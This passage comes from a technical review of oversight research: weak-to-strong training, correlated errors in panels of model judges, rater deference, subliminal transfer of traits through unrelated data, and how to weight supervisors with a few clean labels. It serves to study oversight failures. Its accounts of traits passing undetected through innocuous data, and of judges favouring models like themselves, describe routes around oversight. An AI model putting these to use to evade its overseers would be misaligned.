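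Part of the correlation is built into the measure. An error counts only if the student's score is below 0.25, so a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can't make one. In the three settings with the fewest cases, the standard deviation of the scores was only about 0.12, so a score of 0.25 is about two standard deviations below 0.5. Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory.

The study doesn't show whether students copied these errors. The students saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, so a near-tie looked the same as a strong preference. A confident error could be an exaggerated copy of the supervisor's wrong choice, or it could come from the student's pretraining or what it learned on other questions, and the measure counts all of these together.

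### Students that already share their supervisor's mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a student gains less from a supervisor whose mistakes resemble its own. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

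similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they will agree on about 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for every option, so it also accounts for how confident they are.

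Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. They measured the similarity of each pair before the student saw any of the supervisor's labels, then trained the student with the confidence term of Burns and colleagues. Students gained much less from supervisors that were similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

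Most of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gain. The 180 training runs reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 180 independent runs. The result fits the prediction that students copy errors they can express, but similar mistakes are only indirect evidence of similar features. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the difference in gain. Testing that would require making models less similar without changing their abilities.

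They also compared the trained students with copies trained on true labels. On questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some things from the supervisor that the copy had not learned from true labels.

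The performance gap recovered is calculated with the copy's accuracy as the ceiling, but these results imply that the real ceiling is higher. On average, supervisors scored 79.2%, their students 82.5% and the copies 86.3%. A student that was right whenever either its supervisor or the copy was right would have scored 89.2%.

Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

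Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers, so training one model on another's outputs is less likely to explain the trend. If the trend continues, supervisors that don't share a capable student's errors will become harder to find.

### Panels of model judges

A developer might try to cancel out individual judges' errors by taking a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how well this works with nine models that seven developers released in 2024 or 2025. For each pair of short texts, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

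Kohli recorded which questions each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. If the average correlation among k judges is r, their votes contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Averaging the nine judges' errors leaves 46% of the variance of a single judge's errors, compared with 11% if the errors were independent.

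| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, first dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Implication, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first dataset, Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason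 step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli trained no students, so the study doesn't test whether students copy expressible errors, but it does measure how much error averaging the judges' labels could remove before training. As with the ensembles of Xu and colleagues, a student trained on the whole panel's labels would still learn from the judges' shared mistakes.

Panels of ten people did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But that comparison can't detect mistakes that most people make, because it treats the majority's answer as correct.

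### Raters who defer to the model

Human errors can also depend on the answer a model has given. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people assess an AI system's answers and research them online. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Neither of the simple oversight procedures in the study had an overall advantage.

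Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work in which a simple procedure had seemed to help. They suggest that much of the benefit came from people answering the questions they knew the answers to and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This provides no oversight of the questions people can't answer, which will become more common as models take on harder work.

Suppose a rater knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 40, of which 30 are right. The labels are 90% correct, and all ten wrong ones are mistakes the model already makes. If the developer then trains the same model on these labels, the wrong ones won't correct those mistakes. Ten random mistakes would be less harmful, since the student could avoid learning at least some of them. In the geometric picture, the student class always contains the student's own current answers,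 so the errors produced by deference are especially easy to copy. The experiment shows that human error isn't simply random noise, but it measured people's confidence and did not train a model on their judgements, so it doesn't show how much of that error a student would inherit.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The experiments described so far involved errors in the labels. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a supervisor's trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything else, then train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy answers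 "cat" more often than it did before the training.

A toy model shows how this can happen. It has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its output on number questions is a, and its liking for cats is a + b. Training the supervisor to like cats increases both weights, say to 0.1, so its liking for cats rises to 0.2 and its output on number questions rises to 0.1. The student also starts with both weights at zero, and is trained only to match the supervisor's output of 0.1 on number questions. This raises a to 0.1 and leaves b at zero, so the student's liking for cats is 0.1, half the supervisor's.

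Now suppose a second student has the same output on number questions, but its liking for cats is b − a. The same labels give it a liking for cats of −0.1. Both students match the supervisor perfectly on the training questions, so a picture drawn only from labelled outputs shows them as the same point, with a misfit of zero. Adding a coordinate for cats would not help predict their liking for cats, because the training data contain no questions about cats and every value of that coordinate gives the same loss. That liking depends on how each student's weights connect number questions to cat questions, which the picture leaves out.

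### The theorem about gradient steps

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first example. Kitkana and Arora (2026) explain in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the theorem concerns a single step of gradient descent by a student that starts with the same weights as its supervisor. That step moves the student towards the supervisor's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever inputs the student trains on.

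For squared loss, the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the supervisor its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the training outputs. The supervisor's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η, with constant factors absorbed into η, therefore changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this change by Δ, weight by weight, and adding up gives

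η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The student's step therefore never points away from the supervisor's. If Δ was itself a gradient step that lowered the loss on the trait, the student's step lowers that loss too, provided it is small enough. The exception is when JΔ is zero, which means that the trait has left no trace in the training outputs.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) also uses a projection, but in weight space. It calculates the part of Δ that a student can recover from the training outputs. With no penalty on the weights, this part is the projection of Δ onto the directions that affect those outputs. In the toy model, the projection turns (0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0).

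They tested the idea by teaching a supervisor to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then training students to match only its outputs for handwritten digits. They calculated how much of the trait should be visible in those outputs and measured how much the students acquired, relative to the supervisor. Both values were close to zero for convolutional networks. The calculated value was 0.11 and the measured value 0.41 for a small standard network, compared with 0.73 and 0.95 for a quantum neural network (a trainable quantum circuit). The calculation ranked the network types correctly but underestimated how much the students acquired, and each measured value came from only three to five runs.

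The theorem covers one step, whereas training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora examined longer training with a network that had ten outputs for digits and three spare ones. The supervisor learned to recognise digits. The student had the same starting weights as the supervisor and learned only to match the supervisor's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each student update that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

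The experiment changed only this part of the update, so it is strong evidence that this part caused the transfer in this network. It also confirms that misfit can't detect the transfer, since students with and without the trait fitted their training data equally well. Using the same fix elsewhere would require knowing which trait to remove. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the influence travels through the layers shared by the digit outputs and the spare ones, and that more spare outputs let more of it through.

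### How far the effect extends

In language models, the effect depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a supervisor with a preference for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% without that instruction. Before this training, the rate was 9%.

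*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed addition to its internal activity that pushes the student towards the trait. It reports that plain gradient descent does not produce this, and that the optimisers developers normally use make it easier. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer in a small Pythia model using plain gradient descent, with all weights trainable and a much higher learning rate.

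They also found weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. Each student learned from numbers generated by a supervisor that preferred a certain animal, while control students learned from numbers generated by an ordinary model. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase in those students' probability of naming it.

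| Supervisor and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for some transfer under its conditions, but not that they are necessary. Tang and colleagues found that some of the signal was in how often each number occurred. When they replaced a supervisor's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer within a Pythia model remained. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

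The theorem doesn't apply to human supervisors, who share no starting weights with a model. It is more relevant when a developer uses one copy of a model to label data for another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that penalties and LoRA, which both restrict how far training can change a model, strengthened the transfer, as did adding more data. A penalty that stops a student from copying errors in its labels could therefore make it more likely to acquire traits that the labels don't show.

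## Several supervisors and the value of a few clean labels

Developers often have labels from several supervisors, such as model judges, written rules and human experts, and must decide how much weight to give each. A natural approach is to give the most accurate ones the most weight. The training method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* adjusts the supervisors' weights to find the more reliable ones. *AGORA* (2026) estimates each model judge's reliability from the judges' ratings alone, without correct labels, and weights the judges accordingly.

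*AGORA* uses its weights to score outputs, so the relevant errors are the judge's own. But when a student trains on the labels, it does not inherit some of those errors. Li and Cai show that the best weights for training a student can therefore be very different from the best weights for scoring.

### Errors before and after filtering

The inputs are again −1, 0 and 1, equally common, the target is y = x, and the student fits straight lines. A steady supervisor labels every input 1 too high. An erratic supervisor's errors are 0.7, −2 and 1.3, the sum of a bend (1, −2, 1) and a slight tilt (−0.3, 0, 0.3).

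| Supervisor | Errors | Supervisor's error | Inherited part | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Erratic | (0.7, −2, 1.3) | 2.06 | (−0.3, 0, 0.3) | 0.06 |

The erratic supervisor has twice the error of the steady one, but its student has about one-seventeenth the error of the steady supervisor's student.

The developer can also mix the two sets of labels, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. The error of the mixed labels depends on a matrix Σ, whose entry Σⱼₖ is the average product of supervisor j's error and supervisor k's error. Its diagonal contains the supervisors' own mean squared errors. For two supervisors,

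error of the mixed labels = w₁²Σ₁₁ + 2w₁w₂Σ₁₂ + w₂²Σ₂₂

A linear student trained on a mixture of labels is the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor separately. Its inherited error therefore follows the same formula, with a matrix Γ that contains the average products of the *inherited* parts of the errors:

student's error = A + w₁²Γ₁₁ + 2w₁w₂Γ₁₂ + w₂²Γ₂₂

As before, A is the error of a student trained on correct labels. In the example, A is zero and the matrices Σ and Γ are diagonal. The diagonal entries are 1 and 2.06 for Σ, and 1 and 0.06 for Γ.

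The most accurate mixture of labels gives the steady supervisor a weight of 0.67, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.46. The best mixture for the student gives the steady supervisor a weight of only 0.06 and reduces the student's error to 0.057, about an eighth as large. A larger bend makes this worse, because the most accurate mixture then gives the erratic supervisor almost no weight. If the tilt also shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the two errors grows without limit. Li and Cai prove the general result with a pair of supervisors like this one.

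The absolute loss is limited as long as no weight is negative, because the student's inherited error then can't exceed that of the student trained on the worst single supervisor. The ratio becomes huge only when the best mixture would have produced an almost perfect student.

The off-diagonal entries can mislead too. Suppose two supervisors have errors of (2, −1, 2) and (0, 3, 0). They seem like an ideal pair because their errors are negatively correlated, and averaging their labels reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 1. But averaging only cancels the bend, which the student would have dropped anyway. Both supervisors have the same shift of 1, so the student inherits it no matter how their labels are weighted in the average.

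We can replace the (0, 3, 0) supervisor with one whose errors are (2, −4, 2). The new supervisor is less accurate, its errors are strongly correlated with those of the first, and giving it any positive weight makes the mixed labels worse. But a student trained on it alone is perfect, because its errors are pure bend. Kohli's effective number of votes for panels of judges is based on raw correlations like these, so it describes the panel's verdicts better than it describes the panel's value for training a student.

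Knowing Σ exactly would still not determine the student's error. For any given Σ and weights, that error can lie anywhere from A to A plus the whole error of the mixed labels, if there are enough directions both inside and outside the student class. Li and Cai also simulated groups of ten supervisors and ranked the supervisors in each group by accuracy and by the error of the resulting student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed in random directions, but 0.34 when the share of error that the student inherits varied widely between supervisors.

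### Two worlds with the same labels

A developer can't calculate Γ from the supervisors' labels because, as with a single supervisor, adding any function to the target and subtracting it from every error leaves the labels unchanged. Comparing the supervisors doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting one supervisor's labels from another's cancels whatever their errors have in common, and that common part can change the best weights.

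Li and Cai construct two worlds to show this. Each input consists of three fair coin flips, u, z and v, recorded as +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The labels are

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

A student trained on supervisor 1 learns 2u + z, and one trained on supervisor 2 learns −2u + z. The target is ½u + v in the plus world and −½u − v in the minus world. The inputs, labels and students are identical in both worlds.

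The flips are independent, so the mean square of any sum of them is the sum of the squared coefficients. In the plus world, supervisor 1's error is 1.5u + z, with a mean square of 3.25, and its student's error is 1.5u + z − v, with a mean square of 4.25, so the gain is −1. In the minus world, the supervisor's error is 2.5u + z + 2v, with a mean square of 11.25, and the student's is 2.5u + z + v, with a mean square of 8.25, so the gain is +3. The student drops supervisor 1's v term, which hurts in the plus world, where the term is correct, and helps in the minus world, where it has the wrong sign. For supervisor 2, the gains in the two worlds are swapped.

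If supervisor 1 has weight t, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z. The unwanted z and the missing v together add 2 to the student's error, whatever the weights. The best t gives u its correct coefficient, which is ½ in the plus world and −½ in the minus world. The best weights are therefore (5/8, 3/8) in the plus world and (3/8, 5/8) in the minus world. Using the weights for the wrong world raises the error from 2 to 3.

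Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds. Without clean labels, no method can guarantee a lower expected error in both, and any method for predicting whether supervisor 1's gain is positive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Unlimited inputs and unlimited training of trial students don't help. Trained on correct labels, the student would have an error of 1, well below that of either supervisor, so it isn't unusually weak.

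### Whether to train a student and how to weight its supervisors

The developer in this example must decide whether to use a supervisor's labels directly or train a student on them, which depends on the gain. If they train a student, they must also decide how to weight the supervisors. Adding two more targets to the example separates these decisions. The top and bottom rows show the plus and minus worlds.

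| Target | Supervisor 1's gain | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | −1 | (5/8, 3/8) |
| ½u − v | +3 | (5/8, 3/8) |
| −½u + v | −1 | (3/8, 5/8) |
| −½u − v | +3 | (3/8, 5/8) |

The sign of v in the target determines the gain, and the sign of u determines the weights. A developer who learned one sign would still know nothing about the other. More generally, for any student trained to the best fit in a linear class, once the labels are given, the gain depends only on the part of the target outside the class, and the best weights depend only on the part inside it.

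If we know that the target is realizable, we know the gain, because it equals the misfit. But that doesn't determine the best weights. For example, if the target is either ½u or −½u, supervisor 1's gain is 1 in both cases, but the best weights are (5/8, 3/8) for one target and (3/8, 5/8) for the other.

A rough upper limit on A can be enough to show that the gain is positive. Gain and misfit differ by at most 2√(A × misfit), and the misfit for supervisor 1 is 1, so the gain is positive whenever A is below ¼. In the plus and minus worlds, A is 1, so the bound allows any gain from −1 to +3, and the gains in these two worlds are the two ends of that range. The limit on A has to come from outside knowledge because it can't be inferred from the supervisors' labels.

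### Supervisors with known training rules

When the supervisors are models, the developer may know how they learned. Suppose each supervisor is the best fit to the true labels that its features allow. Its predictions then show exactly the part of the target that those features can express. The only hidden part is the part that none of the supervisors' features can express.

The supervisors' labels contain nothing in these hidden directions, but their students' outputs may, because a single student feature can mix visible and hidden directions. Li and Cai call the hidden part of a trained student's output its *leakage*, and prove a law with two parts:

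- The labels determine every gain exactly when all the leakages are zero.
- The labels determine the best weights exactly when all the leakages are equal.

Equal leakages cancel when we compare two students, so they don't affect the choice of weights, but they remain when we compare a student with its supervisor, which has no leakage. Under these assumptions, a developer who can work out all the gains can therefore also work out the weights. This wasn't true for the developer who knew only that the target was realizable.

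Perfectly trained supervisors can still leave both decisions open. Suppose the target is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. Supervisor 1 has access only to u and learns u, while supervisor 2 has access only to v and learns v. Both have an error of 5 whichever target is correct. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. It learns one sixth of this feature from supervisor 1 and minus one sixth from supervisor 2, so the leakages are z/3 and −z/3. If the target contains +2z, the student's error is 4.83 with supervisor 1 and 7.5 with supervisor 2. If the target contains −2z, the two errors swap. The supervisors' labels are the same for both targets, so they can't show which supervisor to choose.

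The law requires exact training rules, which nobody has for human experts or commercial model judges. A small error in the rules can cause a large error in the weights if the supervisors are barely sensitive to some part of the target.

### Assumptions about how errors are related

*Label models* rely on assumptions about the errors instead of knowledge of the training rules. The classic method (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement between raters. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that model judges share pretraining data, so their errors may not be independent. The correlated errors that Kohli measured are consistent with this.

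*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) separates correcting for known error rates from identifying unknown ones, which requires stronger assumptions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates how this can go wrong, using a classifier that accepted a larger share of the items that should fail than of those that should pass. Without correct labels, the label model ranked a passing item above a failing one only 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. Correct labels for 10% of the items raised this to 72%.

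Training a student requires a different kind of independence. Li and Cai write each supervisor as a multiple of the target plus an error, gⱼ = aⱼf + εⱼ, and assume that each error εⱼ is uncorrelated with the *students* trained on the other supervisors. Uncorrelated raw errors do not guarantee this, because two perpendicular functions can stop being perpendicular once the student has filtered them, just as two sticks at a right angle can cast shadows that meet at a different angle.

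With this assumption and at least three supervisors, the labels are nearly enough to choose the weights. Let sₖ be the student trained on supervisor k. The average product of supervisor j's labels and this student's outputs is aⱼ⟨f, sₖ⟩, because the error term averages to zero. Dividing this average by the same average for a third supervisor gives the ratio of the two supervisors' multipliers, if ⟨f, sₖ⟩ isn't zero.

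The overall scale remains unknown, because doubling the target and halving every aⱼ leaves the labels unchanged. A developer can estimate the scale from a few clean labels, and adding supervisors does not increase how many are needed. But the gains are still unknown, and the supervisors' labels can't confirm that the assumption holds.

### How many clean labels it takes

A clean label is correct apart from random noise. In the plus and minus worlds, the best weights depend only on the target's coefficient of u. The developer can estimate this coefficient by multiplying each clean label by u and averaging. The target's v term acts as extra noise in this average. If the label noise has variance 1, errors in the estimated weights add an expected 2/n to the student's error, where n is the number of clean labels. This is 0.25 with eight clean labels, the same amount that equal weights add, and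 0.02 with 100.

With m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 independent directions in which their students differ. Let d be the number of these directions in which the target is still unknown. It can be a fraction, since known training rules may reveal part of a direction. The expected extra error then scales as

σ²d / n

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The student's number of features does not matter. Li and Cai prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. Their simplest estimator also pays for any part of the target that the developer's starting guess leaves unexplained, as with v above.

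For example, ten supervisors with no known training rules leave up to nine directions open. If σ², which includes any unexplained part of the target, is 1, then 900 clean labels keep the expected extra error to at most 0.01. If training rules leave only two directions open, 200 labels are enough. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the extra error multiplied by n/σ² was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65. The theoretical values are 2.16, 4.31 and 8.63.

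The number of labels needed to tell whether a gain is positive is proportional to σ²/γ², where γ is the size of the gain, so a gain half as large needs four times as many labels. Checking many gains at once takes more labels only if the gains depend on different parts of the target. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of getting any sign wrong, as the number of gains grew from 2 to 256, the number of clean labels needed stayed between 100 and 110 for duplicate gains but rose from 175 to 749 for independent ones.

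When the developer doesn't know the training rules, choosing weights in this way amounts to *stacking*, an established method that fits a combination of several models' predictions to correct labels. The developer trains one student per supervisor, then uses the clean labels to combine the students. Because the students are linear, the developer doesn't need to train another one on the mixed labels.

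### Clean labels without supervisors

A developer could also ignore the supervisors and train the student directly on the clean labels. If the target is realizable, the error of that student keeps falling as labels accumulate, roughly as σ²D/n, where D is the effective number of features that the target requires. The error of a mixture of supervised students can't fall below R, the error of the best possible mixture. When the developer uses clean labels only to choose weights, the supervisors therefore stop being worthwhile at about

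n = σ²(D − d) / R

With σ² = 1, D = 50, d = 2 and R = 0.1, this is 480 clean labels. When a few features carry most of the target, D is smaller and the supervisors lose their advantage after fewer clean labels. In a simulation of that case with R = 0.1, direct training with a well-chosen penalty overtook the supervisors after a few dozen clean labels if the supervisors' training rules were unknown, and after a few hundred if they were known. Dong and colleagues found a similar crossover with a single supervisor. A developer can't observe R, so can't use the formula to decide when to switch. Li and Cai leave open how well it works to combine the two methods by using some clean labels to correct the student that the supervisors produced.

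Randomly chosen clean labels may also miss rare inputs. Suppose there are 16 equally common groups of inputs, each with its own unknown correct value, and the clean labels have no noise. With 160 labels, the expected extra error is below 0.001. If the 16 groups instead make up only 1% of inputs together, but their correct values can be so much larger that they matter just as much on average, the same number of labels leaves an expected extra error above 14, compared with 16 for no labels. The matrices of average products are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to detect the problem.

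The clean labels must also be right on average. If the people who provide them overrate long answers, the developer will estimate the target plus that bias, and collecting more labels from the same people won't remove it.

### Linear students and synthetic data

These results cover squared loss and students trained with the same linear rule. Ridge regression and early stopping qualify if the penalty or stopping time stays fixed, although the student's error then has an extra term for the interaction between supervisor errors and shrinkage. If the developer retunes the penalty for each mixture of labels, or fine-tunes a whole network, a student trained on mixed labels is no longer a mixture of the separate students. Each set of mixture weights would then need its own training run, and Γ would no longer determine the result. The theory for cross-entropy and other losses is still open.

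Li and Cai used only synthetic data, and they chose the errors behind the 0.34 correlation so that the student would filter some supervisors much more than others. No one knows how often real supervisors differ this much. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that a student gained less from a supervisor whose mistakes resembled its own, but they fine-tuned each student on a single supervisor's labels.

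## Conditions under which oversight would be robust

Oversight is robust if training on flawed labels still produces a student that makes only small errors in use. When nobody can grade the student's work, a developer can't measure those errors and has to rely on some property of the supervisor, the student or the data. Several properties would be enough in theory, but most are hard to check.

### Errors at a wide angle to the student class

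Suppose the supervisor's possible errors form a linear set, such as every combination of a few habits. The smallest angle θ between this set and a linear student class is the one for which cos θ equals the largest value of

⟨e, s⟩ / (‖e‖ × ‖s‖)

over all nonzero errors e in the set and nonzero functions s in the class. At 90 degrees, every possible error is perpendicular to everything the student can learn. At 0 degrees, the student can copy at least one of the errors exactly.

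The student inherits Pe, and the rest of the error is perpendicular to Pe, so ‖Pe‖² = ⟨e, Pe⟩. By the definition of θ, this is at most cos θ × ‖e‖ × ‖Pe‖. Dividing by ‖Pe‖ and squaring gives

inherited error ≤ cos²θ × supervisor's error

At 60 degrees the student inherits at most 25% of the supervisor's squared error, and at 80 degrees at most 3%. If the target is realizable, the misfit is at least sin²θ times the supervisor's error. A developer who knew θ could therefore limit the inherited error using the misfit alone:

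inherited error ≤ misfit × cos²θ / sin²θ

With a misfit of 2 and an angle of 80 degrees, the inherited error is at most about 0.06. If the angle is unknown, a misfit of 2 is compatible with an inherited error of any size.

A single shared direction makes the bound useless. For example, θ is zero if the supervisor might overrate everything by a constant and the student can learn a constant. Adding features to the student can shrink θ but never increase it. The overlap measure of Dong and colleagues is less sensitive to a single shared direction because it takes every angle into account. In their example, an overlap of 10 with 200 supervisor directions let through as little as 5% of evenly spread noise. If that overlap came from ten directions that the two models fully share, the student would inherit all of any error in those ten. If it were spread evenly over 100 directions, the smallest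 angle would be about 72 degrees, and the student would inherit at most 10% of any error.

The angle can't be determined from the labels, and Li and Cai's results imply that knowing the exact size of the supervisor's error wouldn't determine it either. The feature-based measure of Xue and colleagues is a partial check for supervisors that are models. For human supervisors, someone would have to list their habits. A developer with an exact list wouldn't need the bound, because when θ is above zero the labels split in only one way into a realizable target and a listed error, so the developer could fit both and delete the error. The bound is more useful for rough knowledge, for instance that raters' slips are almost unrelated to any feature the student uses.

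### A class that contains the target but not the errors

If the student class contains the target and is perpendicular to the supervisor's error, the student learns the target exactly. But a class too small to contain the target adds errors of its own, and a very large one can copy the supervisor's errors.

The choice of features can matter more than their number. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) use a crude rule to supervise a classifier of film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contains "horrible" more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy the rule perfectly by using just those two words. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and can only guess on reviews the rule doesn't label. A student that trained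 a linear layer on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers, did not fit the rule exactly. It corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and did better than guessing on reviews with neither word.

For one common kind of supervisor, no linear class can meet both requirements. Suppose the supervisor fits the true labels as well as its own linear features allow. Its error e is then perpendicular to its predictions g, and since the target f is g − e,

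⟨e, f⟩ = −‖e‖²

The error is correlated with the target, so any linear class that contains the target also captures some of the error. If the target's mean square is 1 and the supervisor's error is L, the student inherits at least L². In the example of Xue and colleagues, the student inherited exactly L². *What Makes a Strong Model?* describes a similar problem as the supervisor's "blind spots". In its linear setting, they bias the student in the directions it has learned, and more labels don't remove the bias.

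Part of this condition is testable. If the misfit on fresh inputs is close to zero, the class can express the supervisor, including its errors. A large misfit is ambiguous, as before. Testing whether the class contains the target requires clean labels.

### Clean labels that cover the student's directions

Clean labels can remove an inherited error at any angle, provided they cover everything the student can express. This means that, for some c above zero and every function h in the student class,

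mean of h² over the clean-labelled inputs ≥ c × mean of h² over all inputs

No error in the class can then be zero on every clean-labelled input but large elsewhere. The developer can fit the class to the differences between the clean labels and the student's predictions, and add the result to the student. If the target is realizable, the class has k free weights and the label noise is independent with variance σ², the expected remaining error is at most

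σ²k / (cn)

where n is the number of clean labels. For straight lines on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, clean labels that are all at 0 can't reveal a tilt, so c is zero. If half are at −1 and half at 1, c is 1, and 200 labels with a noise variance of 1 bring the expected error down to 0.01.

However, this correction gives the same result as fitting the student to the clean labels alone, so the supervisor contributes nothing. A supervisor reduces the number of clean labels needed only if the developer trusts it in some directions and checks it in the others.

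Coverage is unusually easy to check because c depends only on the inputs and the student's features, both of which the developer has before collecting any labels. But a fully fine-tuned network may have billions of directions to cover. Random sampling can miss rare inputs, and nobody may be able to provide correct labels for work beyond human ability.

### Deployment inputs that resemble training inputs

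All these averages are over the training inputs. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in training and q(x) its frequency in deployment, and suppose that each input has the same correct answer in both. The density ratio is bounded by B if

q(x) / p(x) ≤ B for every input x

Every term in the average squared error then grows by a factor of at most B, so the student's error in deployment is at most B times its error in training.

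This limits the student's error but doesn't protect its gain over the supervisor. The clerk who quoted 9 euros instead of 6 for the middle parcel had an error of 3, and the trainee, who was one euro too high on everything, had an error of 1. If only 10% of the parcels in deployment are middle-sized and the rest split evenly between the other two sizes, the clerk's error falls to 0.9 while the trainee's stays at 1. The gain falls from 2 to −0.1, although B is only 1.35.

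Small differences in many features can also make B enormous. Suppose an input has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" half the time in training and 60% of the time in deployment. An input with 100 yeses is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as common in deployment. Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients face the same problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that measuring more variables makes it less plausible that the two groups overlap, because the extra variables make it easier to predict who received the treatment. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) notes that if a single variable follows a bell curve in each group, the ratio is limited in both directions only if the two curves are identical.

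If an input never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit the error. Suppose the target is y = x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. A student trained on −1, 0 and 1 learns y = x and makes no errors in training, but at x = 10 its squared error is 81.

A weaker condition is enough for linear students. *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023) requires only that the features' covariance in deployment be at most B times that in training, which means that no linear function of the features has a mean square in deployment more than B times its mean square in training. If training uses the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and deployment uses only −0.5 and 0.5, the density ratio is infinite. But an inherited error of a + bx has a mean square of a² + (2/3)b² in training and a² + (1/4)b² in deployment, so it can't be larger in deployment. The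 target must still be a straight line at the new inputs, which the training data can't confirm.

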